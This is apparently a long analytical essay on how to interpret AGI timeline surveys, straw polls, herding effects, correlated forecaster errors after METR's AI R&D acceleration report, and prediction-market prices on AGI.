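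Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that match all three answers exactly. This barely changed the overall result, since the fitting errors mostly affected the ends of individual curves. Two other choices moved the dates a lot. Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single estimate, on the grounds that reporting them separately lets people pick the one they like, and took the median of the curves at each year instead of the mean.

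| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's figure of 2110 for FAOL is slightly earlier than the 2116 in the original paper.

The choice of average matters. If three researchers put the chance of FAOL by 2040 at 1%, 5% and 90%, their mean is 32% but their median is 5%, because one confident answer pulls the mean up. In later years the doubters pull it down. If a quarter of researchers give FAOL almost no chance even centuries from now, the mean can't rise much above 75%, however sure the others are, which is how a survey can produce an 80% date of 2843. Opinion about FAOL by 2080 or 2100 splits into a large group near zero and another near certainty, so a 50% date of 2110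 describes few researchers' views.

Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and only moderate confidence that the two questions belong together. Combining them makes sense if HLMI and FAOL are the same event; otherwise, 2073 is not a date for either. Adamczewski's advice to drop the single headline year doesn't depend on settling this. A summary could instead report that researchers give automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It could also show how much they disagree by adding that the middle half of them put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

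### A risk of 5%, or of 1 in 15 million

The largest wording effect in this area comes from a public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofit that ran the related 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked people how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others had to complete "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

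Both formats probably push people toward certain answers. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% on a percentage scale because those numbers look small. After reading about lightning, the same person may feel that 1 in 20 is absurdly high and give odds of one in millions. Because the format and the examples changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But the size of the shift suggests that most people had no particular number in mind.

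This matters for ESPAI, whose best-known result is also a median of 5%. AI Impacts replied that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant tiny numbers. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of advanced AI did not give lower figures than the rest, though one might expect them to if reflection made the risk look tiny.

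A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, said the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants than among the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute measured the effect only in the public.

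ESPAI varied the wording of its extinction question. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, others the chance of this within 100 years, and others the chance of it happening because humans could not control AI. The medians were 5%, 5% and 10%. The last should not be the highest, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Doubling is a small inconsistency next to a factor of 750,000, but all three versions asked for percentages, so they can't show what researchers would have answered in the "1 in X" format.

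This problem affects ordinary timeline polls less. A voter who gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance would have little trouble writing "1 in 2.5". The format matters most for outcomes that people consider very unlikely, so a forecaster should be especially wary when a poll reports a 3% or 5% chance of something most voters think will not happen.

### The 23% chance of rapid progress

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first report from the panel of the same name (LEAP). One question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee in some homes. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, find new cures for cancer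 and outcompete any human software engineer. The "moderate progress" scenario fell between the two.

The panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The institute announced these estimates as if they were probabilities of the scenarios, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

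Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the announcement on several grounds, including that the report had left out the words "best matching" in places, although the closest of three scenarios may still not be close. One of the report's authors quickly agreed to restore them.

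Yarrow later added that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote may have an 80% or 90% chance of winning. Likewise, two panellists could both answer 30% for "slow" even if one is almost certain of that share and the other thinks it only slightly more likely than not. The report's author defended the original presentation, but the institute rewrote it in early December, after the blogger titotal raised the same point. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of the panellists will say AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

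The original wording misled people who knew the survey well. A forecaster on the panel told Yarrow to raise their own probability of AGI because of the 23% figure, then admitted misreading the question and withdrew most of the argument.

Yarrow's main complaint was about anchoring, where a number or example in a question pulls answers toward it, and it is still unresolved. Yarrow thought that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, and that offering it as the minimum would lead panellists to expect a lot of progress. No option described a world in which AI had barely improved since 2025. Yarrow noted, for instance, that Metaculus users did not expect capable household robots until mid-2032. The report's author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved. AI has since improved fast enough to make the scenario look less extravagant than it did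 to Yarrow, but that does not show whether the scenario influenced the answers.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that anyone expecting less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it as the best match. He said that if the panellists had thought the slow scenario set a very high bar, they would have given it much more than 28%. Yarrow answered that the results alone can't reveal an effect of wording, because nobody knows what the panel would have said to a different question. ESPAI supports Yarrow here, since nobody could have guessed from its date of 2047 for HLMI that asking about occupations would give 2116. The institute could settle the matter by giving half the panel a fourth option, "little or no progress since 2025", and comparing the two halves. The report's author said that LEAP was already testing the effects of wording.

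### Questions settled by a later vote

LEAP asked about votes because no official record will show whether AI progress was "rapid" by 2030, so the organisers plan to let the panel decide. The vote will produce a definite number, so they can reward accurate forecasts of it. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution, meaning that the outcome is whatever a group of people later judge it to be.

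How closely the expected vote matches the probability of the event depends on how much the voters will agree. Let *p* be the probability that the event happens, *a* the share of the panel that would say so if it did, and *b* the share that would say so even if it did not. Then

expected share of the vote = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If the outcome will be obvious to everyone, the whole panel will report rapid progress if it happens and nobody will if it doesn't, so the expected share reporting it equals its probability. If the voters will disagree, a 23% share is consistent with a range of probabilities. A panellist who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to report it if it happens and 17% if it doesn't, should answer 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17% = 23.3%. Another who gives it a 30% chance, and expects shares of 70% and 3%, should answer 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 3% = 23.1%.

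Asking forecasters to predict a poll result creates a separate problem when the outcome will be obvious by the time of the poll. Yarrow gives the example of predicting what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that Iceland's Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might reasonably predict 100%. That is the best answer if the penalty is the size of the error, but if the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the average, 51%. Panellists who don't know the scoring rule, or don't think about it, may answer either way, which makes the average of their answers hard to interpret.

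A vote on whether AGI has arrived would face both difficulties. LEAP's rules would help by defining what counts as a capability. An AI system must be able to do the work at a computing cost no higher than the salary a suitable professional would have earned in 2025 for the same time. It must also usually be at least as reliable as the professionals who did the work in 2025. But the panel would still have to decide how many capabilities make a system general, and people who already disagree about what AI can do today will probably disagree about that too. Forecasters would therefore have to predict the panel's standards as well as the progress of AI.

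### Reading a one-line poll

A typical social media poll offers far less guidance than ESPAI or LEAP. "AGI by 2030?", with buttons for yes and no, leaves voters to decide for themselves:

- whether AGI must do physical work or only work on a computer
- whether it must match a typical person, a good professional or the best expert
- whether it must be cheap and reliable, and whether anyone has to be using it
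- whether "by 2030" includes the year 2030
- whether to allow for wars, laws or a deliberate slowdown
- how likely AGI has to be before the right answer is "yes"

Careful forecasters settle most of these points in advance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define the milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and lose all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A reader who expects governments to intervene can adjust this forecast, but can't do the same for a poll without knowing whether its voters took intervention into account.

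The effect on a yes-or-no vote can be large. Imagine voters who all hold the same beliefs about AI and press "yes" if they think the answer is more likely than not. Their votes depend on how they read the question:

| What the voter takes "AGI by 2030" to mean | Chance, according to every voter | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all computer-based work by the end of 2030 | 55% | Yes |
| AI can do all computer-based work by the end of 2029 | 45% | No |
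| AI can do all work, including physical work, by the end of 2030 | 20% | No |
| Employers have handed most computer-based work to AI by the end of 2030 | 10% | No |

If 70 of 100 of these voters choose the top reading, the poll shows 70% for "yes", though none of them thinks AGI by 2030 is more than 55% likely on any reading. If a similar poll a month later shows 40%, opinion may seem to have fallen sharply, even though the only change was that the organiser mentioned robots.

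## What happens when voters can see how others voted?

The Effective Altruism Forum's poll let people see individual votes before adding their own, and other sites show a running total, an average or a thread of comments. Voters may herd, meaning they move their answers toward the ones they can see. Herding can make an average less accurate, but people can also learn from each other, and experiments have found both effects.

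### Three experiments

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, answered every question five times and earned money for each estimate within 40% of the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's individual answers for another two, and nothing for the other two.

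When students could see other answers, their estimates became much less spread out, but the group's error barely changed. By the equation for averages given earlier, the students' individual estimates must have become more accurate on average.

As the students revised their answers, the truth ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an outside observer had to include about two more of the twelve answers to be sure of bracketing it. The students also became more confident than those who had not seen other people's answers. After five rounds, the group agreed closely and was highly confident, but its answers were hardly more accurate.

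Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported a more encouraging result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They recruited 1,040 people online, put them in groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered alone, then revised twice. In 13 groups, each person saw the average answer of four others. In the other 13, 39 people saw only the answer of one central person. Another 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

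The table gives the error of the group's average, measured in standard deviations of the first answers.

| What people saw | First answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four others | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One central person, whose answer pulled the group toward the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One central person, whose answer pulled the group away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.68 |

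Where everyone had equal influence, the spread of answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55, yet the average became more accurate in 12 of the 13 groups. People who started further from the truth revised their answers more, even after the researchers allowed for how far they were from their neighbours, so the average moved toward the more accurate people. Being accurate on one question barely predicted being accurate on the next, so people probably sensed, question by question, when they were guessing. In a later experiment with financial forecasts, however, the group averages did not improve.

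Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor studied votes that have no correct answer. In a five-month experiment, which MIT News described in 2013, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments on a site similar to Reddit to start with a fake upvote, a fake downvote or neither. The next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also enough sympathetic upvotes to cancel them out. This tendency to follow earlier upvotes appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics or IT.

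Taylor's team followed the same users over time and found that the fake votes changed how those users judged comments (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). The team found little evidence that the fake upvotes worked by drawing in people who like to upvote.

### Why the results differ

The results of the first two experiments differ less than the papers' conclusions suggest. The spread of guesses fell steeply in both. The group's error fell by 11% in the equal-influence groups of Becker and colleagues, and slightly in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, mostly among students who saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this slight fall to their use of the mean as the average. Most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses inflated the mean. For the murders question, the truth was 198, the median guess 170 and the mean 838. Seeing an inflated mean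 pulled the low guessers up toward the truth.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments, including the two above, with 2,885 participants. When first guesses had a long tail of very high numbers, groups tended to do better if a few people had most of the influence, but equal influence worked better when the guesses were spread evenly around a centre.

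This matters for timeline polls because dates for AGI have a long tail. Suppose five voters expect AGI in 5, 8, 10, 12 and 265 years, and it arrives in 15. Their mean is 60. If the voter who said 10 influences the group so that its final answer is one third that voter's estimate and two thirds the mean, the answer becomes 43, which is closer to 15. The answer also improves if the influential voter said 5, 8 or 12, but if they said 265, it becomes 128. The median, 10, is closer than any of these without any voter influencing the others, which is another reason to summarise timeline polls by their medians.

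*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a modelling study, concludes that nobody can say whether influence helps in general, because that depends on how diverse and accurate the group is to begin with. If the group's average is already right, any change to it makes it less accurate.

In straw polls on AI, as in the upvote experiment, voters gain nothing by being right. They also lack the self-knowledge that seems to have helped the groups guessing calories. Most people can tell when they have no idea how many sweets are in a jar, but the voters who refuse to change their answers about AGI may be the most enthusiastic or the most sceptical. The average would then move toward their answers, whether or not those answers are accurate.

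### Running totals, community predictions and comments

Showing people a running total before they vote is the closest thing in polling to the fake upvote. Suppose a community is evenly split on whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and one voter in ten backs whichever side is ahead. Once one side has a settled lead, it gets all of those votes and half of the rest, or 55%. With 1,000 votes, 55% looks like a clear majority, but which side gets it depends on chance among the first few voters.

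Crowd forecasting sites such as Metaculus show users a community prediction, which combines everyone's forecasts into one. In the Zurich experiment, the truth ended up further toward the edge of the group's answers when students saw only the average than when they saw every answer. A few students also entered absurdly large numbers to see how far they could push up the displayed average, and the researchers had to remove those answers.

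There is little direct evidence about herding on Metaculus. A good test would hide the community prediction from randomly chosen users, but no published study appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from Estimize, a site where professionals, amateurs and students forecast company earnings. WashU Olin's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) describes a study by Zhi Da and Xing Huang, who found that the crowd's average was more accurate when its members knew less about each other's estimates. Even when users could see the other estimates, the average beat the Wall Street consensus nearly 57% of the time. Experiments that hid information from randomly chosen users confirmed the finding, and from November 2015 Estimize hid other people's estimates from its forecasters.

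On sites that score users and show them the crowd's average, moving toward that average tends to improve a user's score, so herding can be the sensible choice for each user. But the site then loses any information that only that user had. Rewarding individual accuracy doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse.

Comment threads give extra weight to people who write a lot or argue well. Almaatouq and colleagues therefore treat open discussion as a case of concentrated influence. Comments can also include information that a numerical forecast can't. In a 2025 forum poll on whether AGI by 2028 was more likely than not, several commenters pointed out that the definition the organiser had linked to was surprisingly easy to meet. One voter, who had put the chance at about 40%, admitted not having read the definition and said 50% or more would be fair under it. Another voter explained their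 vote only by naming *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that the organiser had mentioned when introducing the poll.

### How many separate opinions a poll contains

A standard formula shows how much information is left when voters' errors are correlated. Suppose *n* voters each miss the truth by a typical amount σ, and the errors of any two voters have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

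σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With independent voters, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters who would do as well:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 200 voters with a correlation of 0.2, this is 200 / 40.8, or about 5. The next table shows how little extra votes help.

| Voters | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
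|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 200 | 67 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 2 |

However many people vote, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*. The formula also gives the right answer for the earlier example, in which 60 of 64 voters copied the other four, 15 to each. Each voter shares an answer with 15 of the other 63, so the average correlation is 15/63 and the effective number is 64/16, or 4.

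This effective number is calculated differently from Meng's, which measures how much accuracy a poll loses because of who chooses to answer. A poll can have both problems at once.

A forecaster can't estimate *r* from a single poll. If voters typically miss by 8 years and the correlation is 0.2, the average of 200 votes typically misses by 3.6 years. But a shared error doesn't widen the spread of votes, so a margin of error calculated from that spread would be only about half a year. Measuring *r* requires many resolved questions answered by the same people, which AGI polls don't have, so a forecaster should try several values and see whether the conclusion holds.

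### When everyone reads the same report

Voters' errors can be correlated even if nobody sees anyone else's vote, because voters rely on the same evidence. Unlike a voter who copies, one who reads the same report as others still adds their own judgement of it. If a report is typically off by 3 years and each reader's interpretation adds an error of 6 years, one reader typically misses by 6.7 years and the average of 100 readers misses by about 3.1. The readers' misreadings mostly cancel, but the report's own error remains, so adding more readers cannot bring the typical miss below 3 years. The correlation between readers is 9/45, or 0.2, and their effective number is again close to 5.

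In November 2026, one report led a group of well-known forecasters to change their forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so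 outsiders can't check much of it.

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. All six authors agreed, although in August even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates among them, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by that month had been less than 4%. They named the METR report as the biggest single reason for the change in their forecast.

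When six experts base their forecasts on the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. Suppose each expert thinks fast and slow progress equally likely, then reads a report that is four times as likely to appear if progress is fast. Each should now put the odds of fast progress at 4 to 1, or 80%. Treating the six forecasts as separate evidence would give odds of 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1, but the right answer is still 80%, because there is only one report. The same is true of a stronger report. If it justified odds of 20 to 1, all six experts should reach 95%, and the sixth forecast would still add almost nothing.

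The authors' agreement does add some information, because each could have decided that the evidence was too weak or too heavily redacted to overturn their model, and none did. Their post also used six forecasting methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but these methods are not independent either. One keeps only the model runs that match METR's estimate, another extends a chart that Anthropic published, and two use self-reported productivity gains, which the authors think may be too high. If researchers overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

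The public also heard the same finding from many other sources. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried it on the day of publication. A day later, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. She thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on the post. On 19 November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. A reader who saw all of these within two weeks might feel that evidence was coming from everywhere, and a poll taken that week would have picked up that feeling.

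### How forecasters' dates move together

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published their past median dates for AGI, so outsiders can see how the two have influenced each other.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | 4 |

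Most of the narrowing came from Lifland, who has given reasons for several of the moves. In 2021 Lifland discounted early dates, reasoning that people who already expect them are more likely to be drawn to AI safety. In 2022 Lifland's date moved earlier because progress on mathematics and knowledge tests was faster than expected. Lifland recalls that the move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 came at least partly from spending a lot of time around people with earlier dates. The next move, to 2032, followed early results from a model the group was building. Evidence, the views of people around Lifland and a shared model all pushed toward earlier dates, and few forecasters keep records good enough to separate these effects.

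Since then the two have moved together, and changing estimates of how much AI will speed up research explain much of it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group had lowered its estimate of that speed-up. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become only slightly earlier and that it felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's estimate of the speed-up moved the dates sharply the other way.

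Forecasters outside the group show a similar pattern. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the dates that fifteen forecasters and groups have predicted for this milestone, which they define slightly differently. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again.

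Such moves could come from people copying each other or from everyone watching the same AI systems improve. Either way, a forecaster who has already taken the new systems into account shouldn't also count each person's reaction to them as separate evidence. FutureSearch adds that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their own forecasts will move next. If a group keeps shifting in one direction in small steps, its members may be absorbing old news slowly or waiting for each other.

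### Signs of herding in poll data

An organiser who records when each vote arrived can look for herding in three ways, though each sign can have an innocent cause.

A lead that grows over time may be a sign that earlier votes are influencing later ones. If people vote in random order without seeing each other's answers, the early leader's share should, if anything, fall, since part of an early lead is usually luck. Suppose "yes" gets 55% of the first 100 votes and 70% of the last 100. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 7 points between batches of that size, so a 15-point gap is worth investigating. But the later voters may also be a different group, such as readers of a newsletter whose audience expects AGI soon.

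The spread of answers may also shrink. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, it nearly halved over three rounds among people who saw the average of four others' answers, but went only from 0.97 to 0.95 among those who saw no one else's. With 100 votes in each batch, a standard deviation can easily fall from 12 years to 11 by chance, but a fall from 12 to 7 by chance is unlikely. News can also narrow opinion, so the organiser should check whether the change came straight after an event such as the publication of METR's report.

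Bunching on round years is the weakest sign that votes aren't independent, because people who have never seen another vote also tend to pick 2030 or 2040. Some polls force it, as the forum's line did with its wide steps after 2030. A peak on a year that isn't round is stronger evidence. If 40 people choose 2027 and only ten each choose 2026 and 2028, many of the 40 probably took the year from the same place. We can't tell from the votes whether that was the running total or a famous scenario, but in both cases the 40 should count as far fewer than 40 independent opinions.

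An organiser can avoid most of this investigation by asking for a private answer first, then showing the results, allowing one revision, and publishing both sets of answers. Voters' errors are most independent in the private answers, and the revision lets voters learn from each other. The organiser could also hide the total from a random half of the voters and measure herding directly by comparing the two halves.

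## What do prediction markets and their comment threads add?

A prediction market also shows everyone a running total, its price, but people who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Traders on the two biggest sites, Polymarket and Kalshi, stake real money, while those on Manifold use a play currency called mana. Metaculus has no trading, and its users forecast for points.

### From trades to a probability

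A Yes contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a No contract does the reverse. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects a Yes contract to pay 70 cents, so buying one for 60 cents brings an expected profit of 10 cents. Someone who thinks the event is 50% likely would pay 40 cents for a No contract for the same reason. Buying Yes pushes the Yes price up, and buying No pushes it down. The price settles where the two balance, and people read 60 cents as a 60% chance.

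The probability a site displays is often the midpoint of a range. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had a separate contract for each of several valuation ranges. For $1.50 to $1.75 trillion, Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents. Buying Yes made sense for people who put the chance above 68.3%, and buying No made sense for people who put it below 62.7%. The site displayed 65.5%, halfway between the two. For $2.00 to $2.25 trillion, the site displayed 7%, and the range was 3.2% to 11.1%.

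### Weighting by money

People with more money at stake have more influence on a prediction market's price, whereas a poll counts each voter once. In a simple model, every trader follows the Kelly criterion, betting the fraction of their money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. The price then settles at the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by how much money each one has.

For example, 90 traders with $100 each think AGI by 2030 is 20% likely, and ten traders with $2,700 each think it is 60% likely. The first group has $9,000 in total and the second $27,000, so the price is

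(9,000 × 0.2 + 27,000 × 0.6) / 36,000 = 0.50.

A simple average of the hundred opinions would be 24%. A yes-or-no poll in which people voted for the outcome they thought more likely would show 10% for "yes".

Whether the extra weight helps depends on how the ten got their money. In this model, if AGI arrives by 2030, each of the ten ends up with $3,240 and each of the others with $40. If it doesn't, each of the ten ends up with $2,160 and each of the others with $160. Over many questions, money moves to people who have been right. But a contract on AGI resolves only once, so the traders' influence on its price comes from what they earned on other subjects, or from being rich already.

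Traders can also update their bets whenever they learn something, while most straw polls record an opinion only once. According to Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, the Polymarket contract of that name stood at 14% on 18 May 2026, 1.5 percentage points higher than a week before.

### How accurate are the prices?

The best recent evidence comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs mainly to test AI systems. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from the forecasting sites Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and Infer. Forecasters can see the site's price or community prediction from ten days before their forecasts are due.

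In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 423,396 forecasts on market questions whose outcomes were known by August. The benchmark subtracts the price's squared error from the forecaster's, so a forecaster as accurate as the price scores zero. Dominus recalculated each forecaster's average score on 2,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much it depended on luck. Of the 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did reliably worse than the price, and none did reliably better.

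With 527 forecasters, a few will seem to beat the market by luck. Dominus estimated that about two would, and two did, an AI system called Cassi and the median of 39 superforecasters. On 57 questions, the superforecasters' average squared error was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market price. Other people had singled out both forecasters before Dominus ran the tests, which makes luck less likely, but 57 questions are too few to settle the question.

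The test was harder than "none beat the price they were given" suggests, because the benchmark compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due, which forecasters had not seen. On 3,175 questions, that price had an average squared error of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the older price they had been shown. Dominus estimates that 69 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored better than they would have by submitting the older price unchanged, though some of them were probably lucky.

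Adjusting a market price can make a forecast worse. ForecastBench runs its own AI models on the same questions with and without the price. The models scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made the forecasts worse on average.

The record may not carry over to contracts on AGI. About half of the prices were within five points of 0% or 100%, and the low error is partly explained by how nearly settled those questions were. Forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%. Dominus pooled the four sites, so the figures don't show whether real money gives better prices than play money or points.

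Metaculus analysed all the AI forecasts on its own site and found that the community prediction clearly outperformed simple baselines, though that is much easier than outperforming a market price. The analysis responded to a claim that the site's yes-or-no forecasts on AI were close to chance, which Metaculus said was true only for a small subset of the questions.

Some traders beat the market. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, describes a startup founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is consistent with the ForecastBench result, because the benchmark penalises forecasters who skip questions, while a trader can ignore well-priced contracts and bet on the few that look mispriced. The founder did not expect to repeat the gain, because the AI had already made the easiest profitable trades and rivals with similar systems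 were competing for the rest. As a result, prices on short, checkable questions have probably become harder to beat.

### What the AGI questions show

In the spring and early summer of 2026, answers on three sites differed widely on what looks like one question, whether AGI would arrive by the end of the year.

| Site | What has to happen | Date of figure | Chance by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
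| Manifold | Someone creates and publicly announces AGI | About May 2026 | 3% |
| Polymarket | OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI | 18 May 2026 | 14% |
| Metaculus | Someone announces a "weakly general" AI system | 20 June 2026 | A little over 25% |

The first figure comes from Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, which requires a system that can learn quickly, learn from experience and handle any intellectual task a human can. The Polymarket contract requires only a statement from one company. For Metaculus's "weakly general" AI, according to The Decoder, a single system must solve the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from an image, explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and explain how it works. The three figures are compatible, since a company might announce AGI, or a system might pass those tests, without meeting Manifold's description.

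Kalshi also had contracts on when OpenAI would announce AGI. An undated listing, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, showed a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Subtracting gives 11% for 2027 and 18% for 2028 and 2029 together. The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported in late 2025 that Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of an announcement in 2026 at 11% to 15%.

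Metaculus asks for a date, both for weakly general AI and for a more demanding "general AI". The community's median dates were:

| When the community gave the dates | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| About mid-2023 | January 2026 | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
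| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The mid-2023 date comes from The Decoder, and the early dates for the two questions come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In the latest figures, Metaculus gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

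In December 2024, October 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI was two years away each time. We would see this if people thought AI had the same chance of passing the tests in any given month. A 50% chance over two years is about 29% a year, and after a year without success the median is still two years off. If people were right about this, there was a 59% chance that AI would not pass the tests between December 2024 and June 2026, so the wait is only slight evidence against that view. In the latest figures, the date was about a year away.

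### Why prices say little about distant dates

Money in a contract can't earn interest elsewhere. Suppose everyone agrees that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years, and that safe investments pay 4% a year. A Yes contract will pay 50 cents on average, nine years from now. Investing 50/1.04⁹ = 35 cents today would also produce 50 cents by then, so nobody who plans to hold the contract to the end should pay more than 35 cents for it.

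If everybody thinks an event has a 50% chance, but buying Yes and waiting is worthwhile only below 35 cents, the same is true of No. Buying No for 35 cents is the same as betting against a Yes price of 65 cents, so nobody expects to profit by buying either side and waiting when the Yes price is between 35 and 65 cents.

At 4% annual interest, $1 paid in *n* years is worth *d* = 1/1.04ⁿ today. A contract that pays $1 in *n* years if an event with probability *p* happens can be priced anywhere from *p* × *d* to 1 − (1 − *p*) × *d* without giving anyone a reason to trade.

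| Years until the contract ends | If everyone thinks 50% | If everyone thinks 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 to 52 cents | 10 to 13 cents |
| 3 | 44 to 56 cents | 9 to 20 cents |
| 5 | 41 to 59 cents | 8 to 26 cents |
| 9 | 35 to 65 cents | 7 to 37 cents |
| 20 | 23 to 77 cents | 5 to 59 cents |

Prices are most distorted for unlikely events, because betting against them ties up nearly a dollar to win a few cents. If an event has a 10% chance but trades at 30 cents, someone betting against it has to put up 70 cents for nine years to collect an average of 90 cents, a return of less than 3% a year.

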